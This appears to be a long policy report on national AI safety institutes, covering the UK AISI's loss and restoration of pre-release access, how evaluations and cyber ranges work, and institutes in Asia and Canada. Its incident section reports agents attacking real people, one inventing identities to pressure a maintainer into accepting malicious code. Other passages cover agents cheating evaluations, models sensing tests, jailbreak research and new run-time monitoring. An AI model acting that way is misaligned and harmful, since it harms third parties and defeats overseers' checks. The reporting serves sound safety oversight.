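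On 22 September, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described Opus 5.5 as the second model in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, so it is uncertain whether it withheld anything.

AISI continued its work, publishing an evaluation of another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, on 28 September. In simulations, the model had carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Once a model is on general release, AISI can test it as any customer could. But it stood to lose the chance to report problems before launch and, unless the developer kept helping, access to versions with reduced safeguards. It lacked even ordinary access to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic had not put the model on general sale.

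On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision. AISI would regain early access to models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). Politico's report had named only the first two companies. Google DeepMind is based in London but has an American owner, so a British head office may give AISI little protection from decisions made in Washington.

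Narayan confirmed the next day that AISI would keep testing models before release. Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, reported that he partly credited a recent AI summit hosted by King Charles, which had brought ministers and technology executives together. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported that the White House and the two companies did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions. Lobbying may have changed the administration's mind, or American agencies may have finished the reviews they wanted.

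Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The gap was longer for Mythos 5.1, at 40 days from its launch to the reported reversal. Anthropic launched another major model in that time. When developers release models this often, a delay of a few weeks can cause an institute to miss a model's pre-release period, even if its access is later fully restored.

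### Access that a third party can stop

The concern in 2024 was that companies would not keep their promises. Anthropic had cooperated with AISI for more than two years when, in 2026, it stopped cooperating at its own government's request. The government of a developer's home country can interfere with an access agreement even though it is not a party to it, and AISI's memoranda gave the institute no remedy.

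The White House didn't need a formal order either. Politico described a request to stop sharing, though Butcher writes that the White House "ordered" the companies to stop. In July, a White House official had said that decisions on the timing and scope of releases rested "entirely with the companies", according to Quartz (2026). As far as outsiders could tell, Anthropic was legally free to refuse, but after the June export controls it could not be sure that refusing would be safe.

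One could also read the episode as a success for voluntary access. British ministers regained access in under three weeks, without a new law or any public concession, whereas their efforts in June had failed. AISI had skills that the developers valued, and its work on Mythos 5 had just uncovered behaviour that Anthropic went on to investigate. A less capable institute might have had nobody in the companies or in Washington arguing to restore its access.

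AISI's testers need to know weeks ahead which models are coming, and access restored after launch is of little use to them. The institute therefore can't plan its work on the assumption that a minister will win the next dispute over access. More agreements with American companies would not solve this, because one request from the White House could suspend them all. Narayan said he was "very confident" that the UK would be able to test the latest models, but that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

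## How a government evaluation is run

An institute may have only two or three weeks with an unreleased model, so it does much of the work before the model arrives. AISI spent five months building the hacking test that it ran on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra over four days in November 2026.

### Choosing the risks and building the tasks

Testers begin by deciding which dangers to look for. AISI built its first tests around dangers like those in its founding paper, including cyberattacks and effects on society. In its first year, it focused on models likely to match or beat the best existing ones. That focus is sensible for a small team, but it could miss a weaker model with a dangerous speciality.

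France's institute recommends starting with the decision a test is meant to inform and asking which results would change that decision, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). For example, a minister deciding whether to warn hospitals about AI-assisted hacking needs to know what models can do to a poorly defended network. A test that measures this rarely also shows a developer who is choosing safeguards which requests to block.

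The testers then need tasks they can mark. In a capture-the-flag challenge, a common exercise in computer security, they hide a piece of text (the flag) in a system with a flaw, and an agent passes if it returns that text. In results published by AISI (2024), the best models solved more than half of a set of these challenges aimed at high-school students. For harder tests, AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to chain many steps to complete an attack.

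A model's ability to help make a biological weapon is harder to test, because testers can't safely have it help make a real one. Instead, they ask it questions, have it write laboratory procedures, or describe a failed experiment and ask what went wrong. Human experts or a second AI model can then grade the answers, but testers also have to check that an AI grader is reliable.

Even a simple pass mark can mislead, because a flag proves that the agent found the hidden text, but not how. An agent that finds it through a mistake in the test's setup, for example, hasn't shown that it can do the intended hack. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers therefore have to read the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what an agent did, as well as count the passes.

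### Setting up the agent and repeating the test

A language model only produces text, so testers connect it to a scaffold, which is software that runs the model's commands on a computer and sends back the results. In 2024 AISI's agents could run Python programs, use a command line and edit files. For the harder challenges they also had the specialised software that human competitors use.

Testers then adjust the instructions and tools to get the best performance they can, a process called elicitation. In July 2026, the International Network of institutes completed guidance that covers elicitation, choosing objectives, keeping results comparable and recording what happens in each run.

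The amount of computing an agent may use also affects the result. Most evaluations cap it, partly to control costs. AISI found that raising the cap changed how capable agents appeared, which tasks they could solve and how fast frontier models seemed to be improving. A model that fails under a low cap may succeed under a higher one, and a foreign intelligence service could easily spend more on one important target than an institute spends on one test.

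Testers can use AISI's free tool optstop to decide how many times to repeat each task. It stops the repeats once the estimates are precise or stable enough. This saves money and time, and time is often scarcer before a release.

### Inspect

AISI runs its evaluations with Inspect, software it released to the public in spring 2024. An evaluation in Inspect has three main parts: a set of tasks with answers or marking criteria, a "solver" that controls how the model attempts them, and a "scorer" that marks the results. Testers can test a different model without rebuilding the evaluation. Two organisations can also run the same evaluation with the same settings, which makes it easier to find out why their results differ.

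Inspect can give agents tools and a sandbox, a computing environment where the agent can run programs without reaching the tester's other systems. In November 2024 AISI added Inspect Evals, a collection of dozens of ready-made tests. It later released a toolkit for building sandboxes and Inspect Scout, a program for analysing transcripts. In June 2026 it published more of its research software.

AI safety non-profits around the world have adopted AISI's evaluation tools, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. They include METR, formerly called ARC Evals, which switched from its own software to AISI's Inspect. Using the same software doesn't guarantee good tests. Two groups using Inspect can get different results because one wrote better instructions or let the agent run longer.

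### Comparing models with people

A minister can learn little from a score of 60 per cent without knowing how hard the tasks were, and one way to explain that is to compare the model with people. AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 and based on two years of tests, grouped cyber tasks by the experience a person would typically need. In 2023 models could manage apprentice-level tasks, which require less than a year's experience. By 2025 they had begun to complete tasks that typically require at least ten years' experience.

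AISI found that models completed hour-long software tasks more than 40 per cent of the time, up from less than 5 per cent in late 2023. In chemistry and biology, the models outperformed PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory procedures and troubleshooting experiments.

The biology results are worrying, but they mostly measure the quality of advice. A beginner with excellent written instructions may still contaminate a sample or fail to notice that an experiment has gone wrong. To find out how much that matters, researchers have to give some people a model and others only ordinary resources, then compare how well the two groups do the practical work. Such studies take much longer than asking a model a set of questions, so an institute can't easily repeat them for every new model.

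### Testing the safeguards

Testers check a model's safeguards by asking the version customers will use for help it is supposed to refuse. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that AISI's work covered 22 anonymised models and 1.8 million attempts to break their safeguards. Every model was vulnerable, and the attempts produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, or about one for every 29 attempts.

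That average is a poor measure of a model's safety, because an attacker needs only one method that works and can share it with others. The worst such method is a universal jailbreak, which gets a model to answer many different harmful requests. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated way to produce universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A more useful measure is how much time and skill an attacker needs to find the first universal jailbreak. Safeguards that take an expert several weeks to break still stop most people and give the developer a chance to notice the attempts.

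These defences work less well for models with published weights, because users can change the models. In October 2026 AISI tested one possible solution, removing hazardous material from the training data, on AI models that work with proteins. AISI found this effective and selective, but not necessarily durable if someone trained the model further on new data. Filtering may stop casual users but not a biologist who has the missing data and knows how to retrain a model.

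Safeguards on a closed model also delay misuse until a downloadable model can do the same things. AISI measures this delay by matching an open model to a closed one of similar ability and counting the months between their releases. In July 2026, AISI reported that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two Chinese models with published weights, had about the same cyber ability as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

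If the gap stays at four to seven months, an ability that first appears in a closed model in December could be in an open model that anyone can download between the following April and July. AISI cautioned that its result didn't predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps made by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in spring 2026. Open models are also much cheaper to run, as The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* points out, so more attackers can afford to use them once they catch up.

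### The Zero Energy test

Zero Energy is a cyber range that simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

AISI's earlier ranges contained a planted route in. One of them, The Last Ones, represented a small and weakly defended network, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. Zero Energy had stronger defences and no planted route, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains. An agent could succeed only by finding weaknesses that had survived an expert security review. This made the test more realistic, but the testers couldn't be sure in advance that a solution existed.

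Three OpenAI models tried it without human help.

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time to solve | Median cost to solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

A technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes out of twelve are strong evidence, but they don't prove that the model would always succeed, because a model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would get a perfect score about one time in twenty.

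GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some news coverage compared that time with the five months that people had spent on the range, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that they spent those months building it. The comparison therefore doesn't show how long a human attacker would need.

AISI was particularly struck that, to get in, both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behavior it had not seen in its ranges before. It concluded that the results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber risk, the highest level in the company's safety rules. Under OpenAI's definition, one way a model can reach that level is by devising and carrying out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

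AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do. A setup error also gave the agents more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a foothold in the network. The results are therefore better evidence that the models can take over a network from the inside than that they can break in from the outside. AISI plans to test those two abilities separately in the next version.

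Zero Energy had automatic security controls but no security team watching for intruders and responding, which may matter a lot. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the private company Irregular, gave the model a perfect average score for simulated network attacks but only 52 per cent for evading detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This doesn't necessarily contradict AISI's result, since Irregular's targets may have been harder and AISI's agents had extra access, but it is a good reason not to treat "hardened" as a precise term.

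The other differences from a real company make the results harder to interpret. The range was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the agents had fewer ways in but less to search. Unlike real attackers, they had no internet access. AISI described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". But *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) warns that ability in one setting may not carry over to another. The floor therefore applies to networks like Zero Energy, not to one with an alert security team.

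### Who gets the results

The developer normally hears the findings first but may have only days to respond. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI published its own safety document for the model on 17 November. OpenAI told the Guardian that it had then launched the model with tighter safeguards for risky cybersecurity requests and extra vetting for people who wanted broader access. OpenAI had given the model the Critical rating itself, so outsiders can't tell how much AISI's findings changed its plans.

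Ministers and security agencies can receive details that an institute wouldn't publish, including findings that depend on classified knowledge. The public had to wait until 1 December for the Zero Energy results. In response, the cyber agency NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier models had changed the risks for all organisations.

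Institutes also have to decide how much to tell the public. The Canadian institute argues that institutes should be as open as possible about a test's purpose and methods but withhold sensitive material, such as weapons-related questions and working jailbreaks. Publishing it could help attackers and spoil the test for later models. But outside researchers can't fully check a result without seeing the test, so they have to trust the institute on the most serious risks.

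### When agents attacked real people

In late July 2026, AISI tested seven models in 122 runs to compare an old cyber range with a new one. In ten of those runs, agents took unauthorised action on the internet against real people or organisations, as AISI described in the *Incident Report* it published in August.

In the most serious case, an agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI found no evidence that the agents had caused real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases little more than human vigilance had prevented it.

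AISI had given the agents internet access for downloading tools, so they hadn't needed to break out of their sandbox. Nine of the ten runs used Mythos 5 and the other used GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining five models did nothing similar in 44 runs. These figures are a poor guide to how often each model would misbehave, partly because the runs affected each other. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

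AISI's own mistakes contributed to the agents' misbehavior. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its task. Agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions, so this can't be the whole explanation. AISI hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed that instruction. It had also accepted the risk of giving earlier models open internet access and did not reconsider soon enough as models improved.

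The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI's general security monitoring detected suspicious traffic on the morning of 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. By then the agents had been active for up to three days, and nobody had set up live monitoring of the evaluation.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and made three changes, with support from the NCSC:

- It made staff justify internet access for each test, instead of granting it by default.
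- It introduced monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions during a run.
- It began designing tests on the assumption that an agent may go beyond its task, and added checks that the intended solution works.

On 1 October the AI Security Institute (AISI) announced that it could resume most of its evaluations after a pause of about two months. The pause covered all of September, when Anthropic and OpenAI launched several new models and the White House was also restricting AISI's access.

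Other testers had similar problems. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations that summer, usually by basic means such as exposed passwords. This was a quick change from December 2025, when AISI published its trends report and the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* stated that no model in AISI's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour.

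### Little time, suspicious models and outdated tests

Short testing windows are a bigger problem for agents than for chatbots because each attempt can take days. Testers can start many runs at once, as AISI must have done with GPT-6.2 Astra, since twelve runs of median length would take about 185 hours one after another. But they can't speed up learning from their mistakes this way. If each run takes 42.6 hours, as GPT-6 Astra's typically did, a four-day window allows only two rounds, so testers who discover after the first that their instructions were poor have one chance to improve them.

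Models may also detect that they are being tested, and could then hide an ability or behave better than usual. In April 2026 AISI described an experiment that put an agent built with the free software OpenClaw in a sandbox. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

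The opposite mistake, in which a model takes real people for part of a test, could be more dangerous. In August AISI could not yet say how far the agents in the July incident had believed they were in a fictional scenario. More realistic tests should be harder to recognise, but if models learn that realistic situations are often tests, they may become more likely to mistake a real situation for a test.

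Tests also quickly become too easy for new models. AISI expected Zero Energy to stay difficult for some time, but two models solved it the first time AISI used it. If every new model passes a test, AISI can no longer tell from the passes which is the most capable, although time and cost may still separate them. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra both succeeded on every attempt, but the newer model typically solved the range in about a third of the time. AISI can make the next range harder by adding defenders or removing the agents' head start. If that takes another five months, several more models may come out before it is ready.

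## Singapore, Japan and South Korea: testing tools and guidance for industry

A test like Zero Energy is only useful to an institute that can get new models early and build a harder test every few months. The institutes in Singapore, Japan and South Korea have mostly worked on helping organizations, such as banks and hospitals, that build products on someone else's model. These organizations need to know whether their products work safely, but may have no staff who can find out. The institutes write guides, publish free testing software and bring companies together to work on tests.

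| | Singapore | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI) |
| Founded | May 2024 | February 2024 | November 2024 |
| Staff | – | About 30 in March 2026 | About 30 planned at launch |
| Known funding | S$50 million for the whole centre, from October 2022 | ¥8.8 billion in the 2025 supplementary budget | – |

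### Singapore's three bodies

Singapore made an existing research centre, the Digital Trust Centre, its AI safety institute. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which promotes and regulates the country's digital industries, designated the centre on 22 May 2024, according to Nanyang Technological University's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024). The centre works more broadly on "trust technologies", such as tools that let organisations share data without exposing it.

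IMDA and the National Research Foundation had been funding the Digital Trust Centre since October 2022 with a grant of S$50 million, then about US$35 million. The grant pays for all the centre's research and training, so S$50 million is the most the institute could have received from it and a poor guide to the institute's actual budget.

Three organisations divide the work. The university centre does the research, initially on testing, safer model design, governance and "content assurance", which includes detecting AI-generated material. IMDA makes policy and funds much of the other work. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, maintains testing software and works with companies. Singapore's best-known contributions to AI testing therefore come mainly from IMDA and the foundation rather than the institute.

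### AI Verify and Moonshot

IMDA launched the first of these tools, AI Verify, in 2022. It combines technical tests with a questionnaire about how a company manages its AI, based on eleven principles such as fairness, transparency and human oversight. The technical tests suit older kinds of AI that sort or predict. A bank could use them to check whether a model that scores loan applications treats men and women differently. They are of little use for testing a chatbot, which may answer the same question in many different ways.

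The foundation released Moonshot, a toolkit for testing large language models, in May 2024. A tester connects it to a model or a finished application, then picks a "recipe", which pairs a set of questions with a scoring method, or a "cookbook" of several recipes on one theme. Moonshot sends the questions, scores the replies and produces a report. It also has a red-teaming mode, in which people write hostile prompts and automated modules reword them to see whether a small change gets past the safeguards.

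AISI's Inspect is a similar tool, but most of its users are researchers who write code. Moonshot has a web interface and ready-made test bundles, which make it easier to use for a company without an AI laboratory. Its main weakness is that ready-made tests don't cover facts specific to each company. A bank's chatbot can score well on a standard set of questions about offensive language and still tell a customer the wrong overdraft fee, because no standard set contains that bank's fees.

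### The assurance pilot

In February 2025 IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation began the Global AI Assurance Pilot to find out how testing works on products that companies use. The foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes how the organisers paired 17 companies that had put generative AI applications into use with 16 specialist testing firms. The organisations came from Singapore and eight other places and covered ten industries, and more than 100 people took part.

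The AI Verify Foundation gives two reasons why testing an application differs from testing the model inside it. The acceptable error rate depends on the use, and is much lower for a clinical tool than for a customer service chatbot. An application can also fail in more places, because the company has to connect the model to its own data and systems. Suppose a hospital's assistant works in five steps, from finding the right record to writing the summary, and each step succeeds 98 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the whole process succeeds only about 90 per cent of the time.

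The organisers published their findings and 17 case studies on 29 May 2025. Deciding what to test took more effort than many companies expected, because the risks that mattered depended on the product. Suitable test data rarely existed, so the pairs had to create realistic questions and unusual cases. Checking only the final answer was often not enough, and testers learned more by looking at the intermediate steps. Many used a second language model to grade answers and had to check its grades against human judgement.

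EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness* reports that people were essential throughout, from designing the tests to interpreting the results. Shameek Kundu, the foundation's executive director, said the technology was "not good enough for us to blindly trust". The need for human judgement limits how cheap such testing can become, because a company that downloads Moonshot for free still has to pay a nurse or a compliance officer to decide whether an answer is right.

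The pilot is a set of case studies and can't show how often such applications fail. Companies that volunteer a product for outside testing are probably more careful than those that don't. The pilot is valuable for its methods, which IMDA has tried to spread. The AI Verify Foundation's *What’s next?* describes a "starter kit" of voluntary guidelines, which covered four risks when it went out for consultation: invented facts, undesirable content, data leaks and vulnerability to attack. In July 2025 the organisers turned the pilot into a continuing programme. *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), an entry in the OECD's policy database, lists the programme's aims as making companies more ready to adopt generative AI, informing standards and supporting a market for testing.

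By 2026 Singapore was also seeking to test frontier models. In June, TechNode Global reported on a memorandum between IMDA and Microsoft that covers joint research on AI agents and on safety in several languages. The two will also work with the institute on a framework for "trusted access" to frontier models. They have agreed only to explore terms, and Singapore has yet to secure access.

### Japan's guides and its virtual institute

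Japan's institute, known as J-AISI, is part of the IPA, which changed its English name to Innovation Platform Agency in 2026. Twelve ministries and agencies take part, along with five research and technical organisations, including the IPA and the science institute RIKEN. A council led by the Cabinet Office sets government policy on AI safety, and a steering committee chaired by the institute's director oversees its projects. The director, Akiko Murakami, is also group chief data officer of the insurer Sompo Holdings, according to J-AISI (2026).

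This structure gives the institute contacts across government but slows it down. J-AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) describes the institute as a "virtual organization" whose partners have different rules for handling information, and says several layers of governance make it hard to respond quickly. Limits on civil service pay also make recruitment harder.

J-AISI's main products are two guides, both first published in 2024 and revised in March 2025. The *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* lists ten things to check in an AI system, including toxic output, misinformation, fairness, privacy and security. The revision added material on systems that handle images or sound as well as text. The *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* describes how a company can test its own system by attacking it, from planning the attack to reporting the results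 and fixing the flaws. For the revision, J-AISI tried the method on a prototype and added the detailed procedures it had used.

Companies found it hard to turn general advice into actual questions and data, so in September 2025 J-AISI released free software that runs tests based on the guides. About ten companies then joined a task force to suggest improvements. A separate working group has more than 30 member organisations, in subgroups on robotics, healthcare, data quality and conformity assessment (checking that a product meets a standard). Each subgroup picks a use of AI, tries out an evaluation and reports on it. J-AISI has also published advice on responding to AI incidents and, in March 2026, a guidebook for companies appointing a chief AI officer.

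In *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), an April draft plan for strengthening J-AISI, Japan's Cabinet Office found that the institute lacked the resources to build evaluation tools or evaluate models itself, and had ended up producing only guides for companies. The plan gives examples of work that others did and the institute released under its name, including a Japanese-language safety data set made by the National Institute of Informatics and an automated testing tool built by NEC and other contractors. Nobody at J-AISI was checking models for hidden back doors or attempts to steer users' opinions.

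Some of that criticism is a little unfair. A small institute that pays NEC to build a tool and gives it away has still done something useful, and the same plan blames the shortcomings on a lack of staff and money. The plan also argued for a bigger budget, which was a reason to stress the weaknesses. But J-AISI drew a similar distinction in a presentation on its working group, writing that it had mostly been "making yardsticks" and now needed to use them to measure AI.

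### Money before people

The Cabinet Office lists ¥380 million for Japan's institute from the 2024 supplementary budget and a total of ¥8.8 billion from the 2025 one, about 23 times as much. At the Cabinet Office's exchange rate of roughly ¥20 billion to £100 million, the 2025 funding is worth about £44 million, two-thirds of AISI's £66 million a year. However, supplementary budgets are one-off, and Japan had not yet decided how to give the institute a stable income.

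The ¥8.8 billion is more than the institute can spend on its own staff of 30, since it comes to about ¥290 million (nearly £1.5 million) each. Much of it will have to go to contractors and partners, and some is for research on the safety of robots that work alongside people. One plan funded from the 2025 supplementary budget, the industry ministry's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026), passes money through the IPA to private companies. It aims to produce one guide and one testing tool for AI agents, three data sets, an evaluation program and a scheme for certifying AI systems. The ministry expects the plan to increase private investment in AI.

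On 19 December 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told ministers to aim for 200 staff at the country's AI safety institute, to match the UK. The Cabinet Office's roadmap sets lower targets of 60 people in the financial year ending in March 2027 and 100 by the year ending in March 2029. To start, the Cabinet Office asked ministries to lend 13 officials for one or two years, including five to work on guidelines for particular industries, data quality and certification, and three to work on security. The institute was recruiting researchers separately. By July 2026 it had reorganised its six teams into three, one of them responsible for evaluation and research.

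The plan gives J-AISI new work on frontier models. From 2026 it is supposed to build a testing environment and then assess whether these models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons or be misused in other ways. Some of the models would come from companies that have signed memoranda with it. Anthropic signed one in October 2025, but the main terms the Cabinet Office lists cover sharing methods, developing tools and exchanging views, not early access to models.

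Japan may also add legal duties. On 18 November 2026 a Cabinet Office working group proposed requiring safety measures and reports to the government from providers of advanced AI that criminals could misuse for cyberattacks or terrorism. *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reported that the rules would cover foreign companies, with penalties only for companies that ignored an order or a demand for a report. Officials would then need staff who could judge the safety reports, which is a stronger reason to build up J-AISI than matching Britain's headcount.

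### South Korea's tests after release

South Korea has several companies that train their own large language models, so its institute has had domestic developers to work with from the start. When it opened, the science ministry planned for it to have about 30 staff. A consortium of 24 companies, universities and research organisations, including the internet companies Naver and Kakao, was formed to support it.

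The institute published its first evaluation of a company's model in December 2025. Kakao's Kanana Essence 1.5 scored higher on several safety benchmarks than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral AI's Mistral 0.3, MLex reported. The comparison is weak evidence that Kakao's model was especially safe, because both rivals were more than a year old. The ministry that announced the result also promotes the Korean AI industry, so a favourable score for a domestic company would be more convincing if the institute also published unfavourable ones.

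By August 2026 South Korea's institute had evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models, none of them before release. The evaluations included tests of the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026) found that South Korea had no legal or institutional channel for receiving a model in advance, and the ministry did not answer when asked whether it would create one.

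The ministry defended its record on openness, telling the newspaper that governments very rarely publish evaluations of commercial models and that the UK had done so only in two joint projects with the United States. The claim about the UK was out of date, since AISI had published results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro the month before. The Korean institute had published results for only one of the 42 models, Kanana, so the public can learn little from its evaluations of the other 41.

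The AI Basic Act changed the institute's position more than its daily work. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* explains that the act put the already existing institute's tasks into law and placed the institute alongside a policy centre and a national AI committee under the president. The ministry now has to judge developers' reports on the risks of their largest models, and the institute is the obvious source of technical advice.

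Those reports may not cover the models the institute knows best, because they are required only for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes six operations per parameter for each training token. Kanana Essence has about 10 billion parameters, so even with 10 trillion training tokens it would need roughly 6 × 10²³ operations, less than a hundredth of the threshold. The largest American models are much more likely to reach it, but the institute has to wait for their public release.

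South Korea has had more influence through standards. ETRI led the work on ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, an international specification for testing AI systems. The work took more than five years and began before ChatGPT existed. A project that long would now span many generations of models. The institute is developing its own methods faster. In October 2026 its researchers presented their red-teaming of multimodal models at its first technical workshop with J-AISI, according to *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介* (Akinai, 2026).

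### What product testing catches and misses

Testing finished products catches faults that a frontier evaluation would miss. For example, a hospital's AI assistant may give a doctor the wrong patient's test results because the hospital connected it to its records incorrectly. AISI could test the underlying model for weeks without finding that mistake. The local language also matters, because developers do much of their safety training in English, and a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may be less reliable in Korean or Malay.

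This route also depends much less on decisions in Washington. The company that deploys an application can give a tester access without asking the model's developer for early access. While AISI was waiting for access in September 2026, a Singaporean bank could have kept testing its chatbot. A government could still cut off access to a released model, as the export controls in June did, but then the bank would have no working product to test.

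Singapore has also partly done what Cavanaugh and Camilleri recommend for Britain. From the start, IMDA wanted the pilot to help create a market for independent testers, in Singapore and abroad. The pilot gave 16 firms practice on real products, which a roadmap or a certificate can't provide. It is less certain whether enough companies will pay for tests once the organisers stop arranging them, especially where no law or customer requires one.

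The largest gap is deliberate misuse, because an attacker can use a general-purpose model directly instead of the bank's tested chatbot. None of the four risks in Singapore's starter kit covers whether a model can help someone build a weapon. The fourth, vulnerability to attack, covers attacks on the application itself.

Product tests are also an inefficient way to find faults in the model itself. If 1,000 companies build on a model with a dangerous flaw, each would have to find the flaw separately, and most could only report it and wait for the developer to fix it. A good test at the developer could protect all of them. Developers often update their models, so a chatbot that passed in March may be running on a different model by June. The company would then have to repeat at least some of its tests, but voluntary guidelines can't require it to.

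The goals attached to the funding could make this worse. Japan's industry ministry expects its programme to raise private investment, and Singapore's sandbox is meant to make AI adoption easier. Safer products serve those goals, because a company will hesitate to try AI again after an embarrassing failure. But an institute judged by how much companies spend on AI has little reason to publish a finding that would discourage them from buying it.

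For a country with few or no frontier developers, copying AISI may still be a poor use of money. J-AISI will have about half of AISI's present staff in 2029 if its roadmap holds, and it will be asking the same American companies for access to their models in the same few weeks before a launch. It could add more by testing new models in Japanese and in the robots and hospital systems that its working groups already know, then sending the results to the developers. For weapons and hacking, it would have to rely on what the British and American institutes are willing to share, and some of that is classified.

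## Canada, France, India and Australia: coordinating and funding existing research bodies

J-AISI must more than triple its staff by 2029 to do what its government wants. Canada, France and India tried to avoid that problem by building their institutes largely from organisations that already employed researchers. In these institutes, a small government office sets the direction, and universities, laboratories or agencies do most of the work. Australia came later and put its institute inside the industry department, where it advises regulators that already have legal powers.

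### How Canada divided C$50 million

Canada's April 2024 budget set aside C$50 million over five years for an AI safety institute, and the government launched it that November. The institute is part of the federal innovation department and is not a separate legal entity.

More than half the money went outside government. CIFAR's *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (2024) reports a contribution of C$27 million to CIFAR, a Canadian research charity that already ran much of the national AI strategy. The other C$23 million had to cover the department's own work and a second stream of projects at the National Research Council, the federal research agency. Officials choose the subjects in that stream, and *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (Government of Canada, 2024) gives cybersecurity and work with other countries' institutes as examples.

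The split made sense in Canada, which has three large AI research centres: Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto. Most of their researchers hold university posts and could take a grant without joining the civil service. A minister could therefore set up a national programme without first getting government pay scales changed.

The institute's mandate included testing models, but at its launch a senior official told The Logic, a Canadian business news outlet, that the government was still deciding which risks to check for and whether to seek access to them before release. By then, AISI had been testing unreleased models for most of the year.

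### How CIFAR chooses projects

CIFAR runs its programme independently of the government, under two academic directors, Catherine Régis of the Université de Montréal and Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto. CIFAR picks a theme, invites applications, and usually funds the chosen researchers for a year.

The choice of theme therefore matters a great deal. Lowey (2025), in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*, reported that the programme would begin with known and emerging risks and leave aside the longer-term possibility that AI much smarter than people could threaten humanity's survival. The second call for small grants, CIFAR's *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025), was open only to projects led by researchers in the social sciences and humanities, so a computer scientist who wanted to build a better hacking test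 would have needed someone from those fields to lead the project.

Canada funds one group of grants through the Alignment Project, a coalition of funders that the UK's AISI started and leads. In July 2025 Canada agreed to invest with the UK in research on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The Canadian winners get money, computing power and expert support, which a small institute would struggle to provide alone.

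### What the grants have paid for

CIFAR announced four groups of awards between June 2025 and March 2026.

| Announced | Type of award | Projects | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Catalyst grants, first round | 10 | C$100,000 each |
| November 2025 | Solution Networks | 2 | C$700,000 each |
| February 2026 | Alignment Project | 4 | C$165,000 each for the first year |
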